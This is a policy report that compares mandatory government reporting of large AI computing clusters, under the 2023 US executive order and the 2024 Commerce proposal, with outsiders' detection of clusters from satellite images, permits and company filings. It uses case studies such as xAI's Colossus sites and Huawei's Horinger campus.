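# Mandatory reporting of large AI computing clusters compared with detection from public evidence

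## What an overseer needs to know about company-built AI clusters

An AI computing cluster is a set of machines connected by a fast network so they can work on one task, such as training an AI model. Companies train the most capable models, known as frontier models, on clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The buildings that house these clusters can cost billions of dollars, and the largest can draw more electricity than the city of San Diego uses on average.

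A government that wants to oversee frontier AI can learn about large AI computing clusters in two ways. It can order companies to report them, as the United States did from 2023 until 2025, or it can work out what exists from satellite images, building permits, power records and company statements, as journalists and researchers do. Some of the largest AI developers use self-built clusters, which they build or commission for their own use instead of renting capacity from a separate cloud provider. Early proposals for overseeing AI through its hardware mostly assumed that developers would rent. Self-built clusters are harder for a government to see into because fewer outsiders know what happens inside them.

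### Where a cluster begins and ends

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers at Meta, describes one of the company's own clusters, which has 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips spread over five buildings of about 30 megawatts (MW) each. Every chip has two network connections. One is ordinary Ethernet, at 200 gigabits per second, for general traffic. The other runs at 800 gigabits per second and carries the intermediate results that chips must constantly exchange while they train a model together. Without the second network, the same 83,000 chips could not efficiently train one very large model.

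Where one cluster ends and another begins can be unclear. Meta designed the 150 MW site as part of a buildout of 1 gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW), so an official could reasonably count it as one cluster or as a piece of a bigger one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of computing power that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. Google, for example, has trained versions of its Gemini model across several data centers (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). A reporting rule therefore has to define what counts as one cluster, and the definition will matter a great deal to a company near the threshold.

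### Why governments look at computing power

AI development needs data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. Anyone can copy data and algorithms almost for free, and nobody has a good way of measuring talent. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why computing hardware is different. It is detectable, because a large cluster needs a big building with heavy power and cooling equipment. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and look up their specifications. Its supply is also concentrated, because TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML produces.

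Being able to quantify computing power probably matters most for a reporting duty, because it lets a legislator write a number into law. But the number is only a stand-in for what the government cares about, and better algorithms keep shrinking the cluster that a given capability requires. An official who has found a data center still does not know which models it runs, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge.

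### Chips, operations per second and megawatts

People describe the size of a cluster in any of these units, and careless conversion between them is an easy way to go wrong.

Counting chips is the simplest way to measure a cluster, but chips differ in speed. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI that estimates how much AI hardware exists and who has it, therefore converts chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak computing speed.

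Operations per second is the number of arithmetic steps a cluster could perform each second at its theoretical maximum. Nvidia rates the H100 at roughly 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and about double that in less precise 8-bit arithmetic, so a figure without a stated precision can be off by a factor of two. At 16 bits, 100,000 H100s come to about 10^20 operations per second, the threshold above which the 2023 US order required reporting.

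The most useful measure of a data center's electrical power is installed IT power, which is the power its computing equipment is built to draw, excluding cooling and other overhead. As a rule of thumb, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW). Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, which is 1.275 kilowatts per chip, or 127.5 MW for 100,000 chips.

The rule gives only a rough estimate. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports a maximum draw of 8.48 kilowatts for one of these servers running AI workloads, which would lower the total to 106 MW. But the server rating excludes cooling, separate storage and the network between servers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts peak site power at about 1.2 times IT power for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 times for most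 others, so the whole site might need 150 to 180 MW. Anyone who quotes a megawatt figure should say what it includes.

Newer chips change the rule because each one draws more power but also does more work per watt. Meta's site uses about 1.8 kilowatts per GB200, or 180 MW per 100,000 chips. But Ardestani and colleagues put the GB200's performance per watt at twice the H100's, so while 130 MW now supports only about 72,000 chips, they do the work of about 200,000 H100s. The owner's settings also matter. Meta's engineers got the most computing out of a fixed power supply by fitting in more chips and capping each at about 80% of its maximum power. A threshold in megawatts and one in operations per second may therefore cover the same clusters when a government adopts them but rather different ones three years later.

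### The overseer's questions

An authority that wants to keep track of frontier AI needs to be able to answer, for each cluster:

- Does it exist? An announcement is weak evidence. Epoch AI lists a planned data center only once construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion.
- Where is it? The location settles which laws apply, which utility and permit office hold records, and where an inspector would have to go. A company with headquarters in one country may well build in another.
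- Who owns it, and who uses it? These can be different companies, and the answer can change quickly. Elon Musk's xAI built the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis for itself. In 2026 it agreed to rent the whole of it to a competitor, Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Ownership may also be split with a property developer or outside investors, as it will be at Meta's planned Hyperion site.
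- How much can it compute?
- When will it be ready? Large sites open in stages. Epoch AI puts the biggest one it tracks, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW of IT power in November 2026 and 1,925 MW on completion in 2028.
- What does the user do with it? OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and training on the one hand and serving its products on the other. Much of Meta's picks the posts and advertisements that people see on its apps. From outside, the buildings look alike.

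### The cloud provider as a second witness

When a developer rents computing power, the cloud provider has a contract and a payment record, and it bills by the chip-hour. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed building on these records. The US government would require providers to verify the identity of customers who use more than a set amount of computing, keep records on them, and report any that fit a high-risk profile. The scheme is named after similar rules that banks have long had to follow. Because chip-hours can be converted into total operations, a provider could tell that a customer had crossed the threshold without looking at the customer's code or data.

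Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a cloud provider could probably use billing information and basic technical data about how its hardware runs to tell whether a big job was training a model or running a finished one, and how much computing the job used. The provider could not tell what data the model learned from unless the customer gave access. An authority could still compare the provider's account with the developer's, so a developer that wanted to understate a training run would need its provider to understate the bill as well.

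Relying on cloud providers to report on their customers has weaknesses. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have close partnerships with developers whose models they host, which gives them reasons to keep those developers happy. The US version of the scheme, under Executive Order 14110 of 2023, was also narrow. It would have required providers to identify foreign customers and report foreign training of highly capable models, but it did not cover American developers renting from American cloud companies. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend it to domestic customers.

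Self-built clusters are harder to oversee through customer identification, because a company that trains a model on its own machines has no customer and so creates no sign-up records or invoices. Egan and Heim wrote that it could be desirable for large technology companies to monitor and record their internal use too, but left the matter to further research. Heim and colleagues went further and treated firms such as Meta as providers to themselves, so that a company could not escape the rules by calling its use internal. This closes the legal loophole, but the developer keeps the records itself, and there is no separate provider with records of its own.

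Other parties still know some details about a cluster. An electricity supplier knows how much power it draws but has no particular reason to know what chips it uses. A chip maker knows how many chips it shipped, but it often ships them to a server assembler, which passes them on. A builder or landlord knows the building. None of them would normally see what the cluster computes, and a company can do without some of them. The clearest example is on-site generation, where power is made at or beside the data center and used there without passing through the public grid. This can leave the electricity supplier with little to report. Anthropic agreed in September 2026 to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators, according to a Financial Times report cited in Stan (2026), *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*. Where it will use them is not publicly known.

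### How much frontier computing power is self-built

Most AI hardware belongs to a handful of companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. But owners put much of this to other uses, so the more relevant figure is what the frontier developers themselves use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five of them at the end of 2025:

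| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median estimate) | 90% range | Main owner of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Cloud providers |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Cloud providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent, Meta |
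| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | The company itself |

Based on the sum of the medians, developers that rely mainly on their own or their parent company's hardware account for about 3.2 million of 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or roughly half. The true share could be a fair bit higher or lower. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how the parent companies divide their chips, and Meta has also started to rent from cloud providers. Still, it would be hard to conclude from these numbers that customer identification covers nearly all computing capacity.

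The two big renters may not keep renting their computing, either. Anthropic has held early talks about leasing up to 1 GW directly from a data center developer, partly to depend less on cloud providers, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers*. Such a developer typically supplies the building and power, and the tenant supplies the computing. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which draws on The Information's reporting, puts Anthropic's data center leases at some $530 billion and its capacity at 1.4 GW in 2025, rising to more than 15 GW in 2028. It is unclear how much of that will run through a cloud provider. SpaceX has moved in the opposite direction and now rents out part of what xAI built for itself, so it could provide evidence of Anthropic's use of Colossus 1.

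### Declared data, inferred data and two tests

Declared data are facts about a cluster that its owner, operator or electricity supplier must report to an authority. Inferred data are estimates that outsiders make from images, permits, power records, company statements and news. Epoch AI's figures are inferred data, and the group says its estimate of a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The true figure for New Carlisle is therefore probably between 740 and 1,450 MW.

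A declaration should be more accurate than detection from public evidence, since the owner knows what it installed. But that depends on whether the declaration is complete and correct. It is complete if owners reported every cluster they should have, and correct if what they reported about each cluster is true. Suppose a company runs five clusters above the reporting threshold. If it files accurate reports on only four, its declaration is correct but incomplete. If it reports all five but gives half the actual chip count for one, its declaration is complete but incorrect.

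The two failures call for different remedies. An inspector can expose a false chip count by visiting the address on the form and counting the chips. No form gives the address of the missing fifth cluster, so the authority can find it only with information from another source. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) make much the same distinction for international AI agreements, where declarations would bring most existing capacity under supervision and detection would have to find whatever the parties left out. They expect detection to fail first as the clusters that matter get smaller.

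## What outsiders can already find out from images and public records

A reporting rule is worth having only if it gives a government facts it could not easily get otherwise. Epoch AI's free public database is already a good source on large AI sites. At its launch, it covered 13 sites, all in the United States, which held about 15% of the AI computing power sold worldwide (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By early December 2026 it covered 99 sites with 15.7 GW of installed IT power, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* put their share of the world's AI computing power at 46%.

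The 46% is an estimate, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. It compares the listed sites with Epoch AI's separate estimate of how many AI chips the world has bought. Part of the rest is missing because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and gives priority to the biggest. But it also expects some sites to be so obscure that no lead turns up, and it thinks the many sites under 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power. Progress has also slowed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a share of 44% for the 86 sites covered in mid-September, so 13 more sites added only about two percentage points, though the world's stock of chips was growing at the same time. Nobody knows how much of the gap is due to sites that Epoch AI hasn't looked for yet rather than sites it tried and failed to find.

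### Finding a site

The researchers start from news reports, company announcements, social media and other people's databases, then use satellite images to find each data center's address. They do not scan images of whole countries. For example, they learned from *The New York Times* about Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Knowing only that some were in Madison County, they searched images of the area for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. They also find some data centers by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

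The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by an imagery analyst who has worked on the database, similarly concludes that images are good for following construction at a known address but poor for finding an unknown data center, because the buildings can look too much like other large buildings. A company that keeps quiet about a site may therefore keep it out of the database for a while, at least until a neighbor or a reporter notices.

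Once they have an address, analysts look for equipment that a warehouse would not need. Rows of fans on the roof or beside the walls indicate heavy cooling. Lines of identical boxes along a building are usually diesel backup generators, and there is normally an electrical substation close by. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten meters per pixel, show land clearing and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images at 30 centimeters per pixel or better. A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, which governments can afford much more easily than volunteers can.

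Images can also expose exaggerated claims. Khazna, a company building a 100 MW data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows that part of the foundations was still missing. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that the structures were only nearing completion around August, unless Khazna meant something unusual by "steel structures".

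### Permits and the cooling model

Satellite images show what stands on a site today, but permits are usually a better source for what the company plans to build. An American data center normally needs an air quality permit because its diesel generators pollute when they run, and local governments typically post these documents online. An application gives the number and capacity of the generators, and often the address, the owner, the number of buildings and even blueprints. Companies often buy enough backup to carry a site's full load, so generator capacity can be a fair guide to the site's size. It is becoming less reliable, because the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than that. Plans also change after the permit is issued, and some places don't publish permit documents.

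Power estimates come mainly from cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses a cooling unit's type, footprint, and the number and diameter of its fans to predict how much heat it can remove. The analysts multiply that by the number of units, then divide by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies to estimate IT power.

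One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. According to a permit document, the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which works out to about 212 MW. But the analyst has to identify the equipment correctly. The group once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

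Estimating the number of chips from a site's power involves more guesswork. The analysts divide IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. If nobody has disclosed which chips are inside, they assume the owner installed whatever it was buying about three months earlier, so they assume a Microsoft site that opened by mid-2025 uses Nvidia B200s. A wrong guess can distort the estimate considerably because newer chips do much more work per watt. At the efficiency of Meta's GB200 cluster, 100 MW supports the equivalent of about 150,000 H100s, or 1.5 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits. That is well above the 2023 US threshold, so some of the sites that are hardest to find would be large enough to report under a similar rule.

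### How good the estimates have been

Epoch AI's cooling model gave estimates between 77% and 118% of the reference value at every site that had one. This range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI found larger errors at first and then tuned the model partly on the same reference data. Some of the reference values are also estimates. Based on product specifications alone, the true cooling capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts. Using several sources helps. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the analysts had six sources, with estimates from 139 to 190 MW per building, and they settled on 147 MW.

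A company's own figures are a better test of outside estimates. SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026, had to file a registration statement with the US securities regulator before it could sell shares to the public. The amended statement, SpaceX's *S-1/A*, gives chip counts and megawatts for both of its Memphis sites. Readers can compare these figures with the estimates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and *Colossus 2*.

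| Cluster | Outside estimate | Company figure |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, about 100,000 H100s, September 2024 | 139 MW of IT power | About 130 MW |
| Colossus 2, first 110,000 chips, autumn 2025 | 200 MW, from 121 chillers | About 210 MW |
| Colossus 2, at least 440,000 chips, June 2026 | 850 MW from cooling, 900 MW from turbines | Over 830 MW, partly a forecast |

The match is close, but the figures the database lists for Colossus 2 are less independent than the table suggests. They are 239, 490 and 946 MW at successive stages. SpaceX's own cumulative figures are 210, 430 and 830 MW, and multiplying each by 1.14, Epoch AI's standard allowance for other computing equipment, gives the listed numbers almost exactly. So the "inferred" power of what is now the largest site in the database is the company's legally required disclosure plus 14%, checked against the fans and turbines.

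Another figure in the filing matches the database less closely. SpaceX put the power draw of all the AI chips installed in its data centers at 1.0 GW as of March 31, 2026. The database entries for early April add up to about 830 MW, assuming Colossus 1 had already reached its present 340 MW. Both could be right, since SpaceX counted installed chips and the database counts clusters that seem to be running.

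Forecasts have been less accurate than measurements. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 GW of total power, including cooling, by July 2026. At the end of November 2026, two of the five, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, were at 676 and 636 MW of IT power. Even with 40% added for overhead, neither reaches 1 GW. Colossus 2 was expected to reach 1 GW in February but seems to have done so between April and June. Epoch's forecast of that site's computing capacity was more accurate. It predicted 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and its latest figure is 1.475 million.

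Entries also lag behind events because, as Epoch AI notes, updates depend on new filings or images. The August 2026 entry for Colossus 2 relied on an image that was seven weeks old. Epoch AI still listed the site at 946 MW in late November, behind Amazon's New Carlisle. Within days it listed 1,246 MW, which made Colossus 2 the largest site in the database, and it had raised its figure for Prometheus by more than 200 MW. The entries had probably fallen behind, since the two companies are unlikely to have switched on half a gigawatt in less than a week. For a large American site, a declaration therefore has to improve on a power figure that is usually within a factor of 1.4 but may be some months old.

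### Colossus 2 and the turbines across the state line

Colossus 2 is in Memphis, Tennessee, but its first power came from Southaven, just over the border in Mississippi. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* notes that the site looked odd from above because there were no turbines or substation beside the building. In mid-2025, xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, where Mississippi regulators gave it temporary approval to run gas turbines. According to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, Colossus 2 had no utility power in May 2026. A rule that relied on electricity suppliers to report large customers would have missed what was then one of the biggest AI clusters in the world.

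Air permits were not much help either, because Mississippi's environmental regulator treats trailer-mounted turbines as exempt from permits for up to a year. When civil rights and environmental groups sued xAI in April 2026, they believed it had 33 turbines in Southaven. The regulator then gave the number as 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May, with a capacity of about 1.3 GW. The counts differ partly because xAI was adding turbines all spring.

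The regulator's March permit was for a separate set of turbines, 41 permanent units with a capacity of about 1.2 GW, and xAI had not yet installed any of them. Estimating the site's capacity from the permit alone would have given roughly the right figure by luck, while adding the permitted capacity to that of the turbines counted in satellite images would have given 2.5 GW. *Musk's xAI Approved for 41 Natural gas Turbines in Mississippi* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that the permanent turbines will also supply a planned Colossus 3, so the permit doesn't show how much of the power is for Colossus 2.

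In spring 2025, photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 turbines at Colossus 1. The Federation of American Scientists says xAI had permission for 15. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines.

Elon Musk's statements about Colossus 2 have been less reliable than images or filings. In January 2026 Musk announced that it had reached 1 GW, but an image published by Epoch AI showed only about 350 MW of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. SpaceX's later filing largely supports the outside evidence, since the first two clusters total 430 MW and the second was probably not running until about April. On November 29, 2026 Musk wrote that a new grid connection would bring the site almost 1 GW more. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility involved, has not given a capacity, date or route,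 and the last approval on record was for more than 100 MW, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026).

### Horinger, where nobody could demand a declaration

No Western government can order Huawei to declare its data centers in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public sources to assess one of the largest, in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye excluded them as unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four finished buildings in the other zones have dense cooling, enough for about 286 MW of IT power.

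Cottier and Bye also checked whether the buildings were running. One image shows what looks like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, some of the fans have colored "ghosts" because the satellite records different colors at slightly different moments and the blades moved in between. They concluded that three of the buildings were in use by August 2026 and that the fourth would follow by December.

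Estimating the buildings' computing power required assumptions about things that no image shows. One was that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier, mostly its Ascend 910C. Epoch AI's matching database entry, *Huawei Horinger*, also scales the buildings' capacity down to about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding district. The resulting estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

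That estimate is precise enough for Cottier and Bye's question of how far China's big sites trail America's. They put Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2, or about 13% at the top of the range. The late-November update to Colossus 2 has since cut the 7% to between 5% and 6%. But the estimate is too rough to enforce a threshold, because a limit of 10^20 operations per second falls inside the range at either 8-bit or 16-bit precision, and an outsider could not say whether Horinger was above it.

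The dates are also imprecise. One building was unfinished on May 12 and running on August 18, and it could have started at almost any point in between. The report came out on November 6, eleven weeks after the August images. The best evidence about the fourth building is a local government notice that it had completed an official "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, so even at Horinger, part of the timeline depends on paperwork that a builder had to submit.

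### What images cannot show

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips in a data center, their type or the power they use. The estimates for Colossus 2 suggest that they were too pessimistic about power, but they were right about the chips. Some buildings also show few useful features from above. Amazon's standard design has no obvious external cooling but can house tens of thousands of AI chips, and in hot countries the substation may be indoors. Analysts also cannot see whether neighboring buildings share a fast network. Epoch AI counts buildings with a common owner or operator as one data center if they are less than about 10 km apart, connected or not, so one entry may be a single cluster, several, or part of a larger one. Ownership can be a guess. In its entry *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, Epoch AI describes the chips at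 a Chinese site as "possibly" belonging to ByteDance. It is even harder to tell who is using a data center and for what. Satellite images could not have shown what SpaceX disclosed in a passage of its filing quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 and that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity there and at Colossus 1.

### How much rests on compulsory filings

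Much of what outsiders know about these sites comes from documents that companies had to file. Air permits list generator capacities, and outsiders checked the cooling model in Omaha against a permit document. SpaceX, xAI's new parent, disclosed its chip counts in a share registration, and they would probably have stayed private if it had not wanted to go public.

Outsiders have fewer such filings to work from in China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published estimates of the country's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. They point out that the biggest tenant files no 10-K, the annual report that US-listed companies must publish, and that several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares. Tracking individual facilities can make up for some of the missing filings. They tracked more than 1,000 and reached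 a figure of over 24 GW, although the full analysis is only available to paying subscribers.

Public records also depend on images. The Southaven permit covered turbines that did not exist yet, and satellite images were needed to count the ones that did. Images are useful for testing a declaration for the same reason. Air permits exist to protect neighbors from exhaust fumes, and share registrations exist to protect investors; neither was designed for overseeing AI. Either can disappear for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an exemption for turbines on trailers or a developer's decision to stay private. The newer state laws that make large electricity users disclose their plans have a similar limitation, since they mainly address the grid. A government that decides against a reporting rule because outsiders already know enough is relying on laws with other purposes to keep producing the evidence.

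## Reporting by computing capacity: the 2023 US rule

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden ordered the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from two groups (*Executive Order 14110*, section 4.2, Federal Register, 2023). Companies developing the most capable models had to describe their training plans, security measures and safety tests. So that the government could keep track of advanced AI, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

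The cluster duty applied to whoever held the machines, whether they rented them out or used them themselves, so it covered self-built clusters, which customer identification misses. The report identified the owner, but an overseer also needs to know who is using the cluster, when more of it will be ready and what it is for, and owners did not have to report any of this. Outsiders can already estimate the electrical power of a large American site fairly well once they have found it, so the main gain at such sites would have been a reliable figure for computing capacity. Satellite images do not show which machines share a fast network, but an owner had to work this out to know whether it had to report.

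Biden left the exact reporting criteria to the Secretary but set interim ones. A cluster met these if its machines were all in one data center, were linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and could together theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The links could be indirect, so if machine A had a fast connection to B, and B had one to C, all three belonged to the same cluster.

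The matching threshold for models was 10^26 operations in total. A cluster that can do 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or 11.6 days, to reach that total at its theoretical maximum speed. Training usually runs at less than half that speed, so a month is more realistic. A cluster a quarter of the size could do the same training in about four months. Its owner would not have had to report it, but the developer would still have had to report the model.

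### What the Commerce Department proposed in 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, was responsible for writing a permanent rule. It published a proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024, and took comments for a month.

| | Interim trigger, October 2023 | Proposed trigger, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
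| Location | All machines in one data center | No condition |
| Computing speed | 10^20 operations per second | Over 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
| One multiplication plus one addition | Not stated | Counts as two operations |

Dropping the single-site condition was probably the most important change. At Nvidia's rating of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second per chip at 16 bits, the 83,000 GB200s in Meta's five-building cluster come to about 2.1 × 10^20, twice the reporting threshold. But Biden's order did not define a data center. If Meta had treated each building as a separate data center, each would have held about 16,600 chips with a capacity of 4 × 10^19, and Meta would have had nothing to report. Under the BIS proposal, only the network connection would have determined which chips counted as one cluster. The rule could also have covered a company that joined distant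 sites into one cluster, if the connection between them was fast enough and counted as "data center networking", a term BIS did not define.

The higher 2024 limit on network speed separates training networks from ordinary ones. Meta's general Ethernet network, at 200 Gbit/s per chip, exceeds the 2023 limit but not the 2024 one, while its 800 Gbit/s training network exceeds both. Neither text specifies whether the limit applies to a chip, a server or a single cable. A typical server with eight H100s has eight connections of 400 Gbit/s, or 3,200 in all, so it exceeds both limits on any reading. With eight connections of 200 Gbit/s, it would exceed the 2024 limit only if speed is counted per server. A company could try to avoid reporting by buying slower connections, but few would accept this because their chips would spend more time waiting for each other.

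Sparsity is a shortcut built into many AI chips. If at least two of every four numbers in a block of a model's weights are zero, recent Nvidia chips can skip the zeros and finish the calculation in about half the time. Nvidia therefore advertises a "sparse" speed that is usually double the ordinary one. Developers rarely train large models this way, so the doubled figure would have overstated what a cluster can do. BIS excluded it, which removed one source of confusion about the count.

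BIS would have required reports from any company organized under US law, including its foreign branches, and from anyone located in the United States. It is unclear whether a subsidiary incorporated abroad would have had to file, or who would have reported a cluster that one company owns and another uses. SpaceX plainly possesses Colossus 1, but Anthropic agreed to rent all of it and might also count as "coming into possession." An authority could usefully compare two reports on the same cluster, but each company might assume the other had filed and not file itself.

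### Deadlines and questions

Notices would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, each covering activities planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify an unclear answer. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

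A company that made a plan the day after a deadline could have left it unreported for three months, then taken another month to answer BIS's questions. xAI says it built Colossus 1 in 122 days, so a company moving that fast could have had a cluster running by the time BIS received any details. MIRI (2024), a research nonprofit, wanted companies to send an extra notice whenever they departed from their stated plans, for example within one business week.

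BIS was vague about clusters that already existed. Biden's order covered anyone who possessed a cluster, but the proposed regulation covered acquiring, developing or "coming into possession of" one. A company that had owned its cluster for a year was arguably doing none of these. BIS suggested in its introduction that it wanted companies to report their existing clusters once and then only changes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, still asked whether a company had to report the same cluster every quarter.

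The bigger weakness was in the questions. A company's first email only had to identify its activities, and the details were to come in its answers. BIS listed four topics:

- training plans for advanced models, and security during training
- who holds the finished models and how they protect them
- the results of safety tests
- other matters concerning model safety or national security.

The list concerns models, although its last topic is broad enough to include a cluster and BIS could have added more. The regulation did not specify what someone with a large cluster but no advanced model of their own would have to tell BIS about the cluster. The list omits even its existence, location and computing power, the three facts named in Biden's order.

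MIRI asked BIS to add a fifth topic on the location, capabilities, usage and security of clusters. Owners would list the types and numbers of chips, describe the connections between them, and give dates and sizes for planned expansions. They would also estimate how much of the cluster's work was training, how much was running finished models and how much was unrelated to AI. Outsiders can only guess most of this information. MIRI also suggested asking about power use and long-term electricity contracts, which an authority could compare with a utility's records, and about any hardware sold in the previous six months.

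### How the number format decides who reports

Neither Biden nor BIS specified the precision of the arithmetic, so the number of chips needed to reach the reporting threshold depends on the number format. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity, so about 101,000 H100s would reach it. Recent chips can also compute with 4-bit numbers, at roughly twice their 8-bit speed. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, but Nvidia rates the newer GB200 at 10^16 4-bit operations per second, so 10,000 GB200s would be enough.

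The table shows the number of chips at each precision and their IT power, calculated at 1.275 kilowatts per H100 and 1.8 kilowatts per GB200, the figure for Meta's site.

| Number format | H100s needed | IT power | GB200s needed | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 101,000 | 129 MW | 40,000 | 72 MW |
| 8-bit | 50,500 | 64 MW | 20,000 | 36 MW |
| 4-bit | Not available | – | 10,000 | 18 MW |

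The same trigger could therefore mean a site of 129 MW or one of 18 MW. The rule's wording could support several readings. "Theoretical maximum" suggests using the fastest format that a chip offers, and "integer or floating-point" excludes hardly any format. But the count was for operations "for training AI", which suggests using only formats in which developers train. In 2023 they mostly trained in 16-bit formats. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in 8-bit arithmetic in 2024, and in 2025 Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model mostly in 4-bit. If only training formats counted, the number of chips needed to reach the trigger would fall as developers trained with fewer bits, even if nobody amended the rule.

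xAI's Colossus 1 had about 100,000 H100s in September 2024, when BIS published the proposal. That is 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits, just under the trigger, but about twice the trigger at 8 bits. xAI could therefore have argued that it did not have to report the cluster at its existing size, even though it was then one of the largest AI clusters in the world. Its plans to expand the cluster might still have made it reportable.

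BIS had already solved this problem in its export controls. Under the October 2023 version, a chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 scores about 15,800 whether one uses its 16-bit or its 8-bit speed. A reporting rule could, in one sentence, either add up these scores for a whole cluster or name 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity as the standard. SIIA asked BIS for a consistent way to count computing, though for training runs rather than clusters, and pointed to a method that several AI developers had already agreed on.

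### The Defense Production Act and the January 2024 survey

Biden's order relied on an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives presidents powers to make sure that American industry can supply what national defense needs. The act lets the government demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, including to study what an industry can produce. BIS holds this power by delegation and has long used it to survey industries.

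Because of this legal basis, BIS had to justify the proposal on defense grounds. It said the government needed to know whether arms makers and other defense suppliers could get good AI models, whether those models were reliable, and whether enemies could disable or misuse them. This may be why the listed questions are about models, since a defense supplier cares about a cluster mainly for the models someone can train on it.

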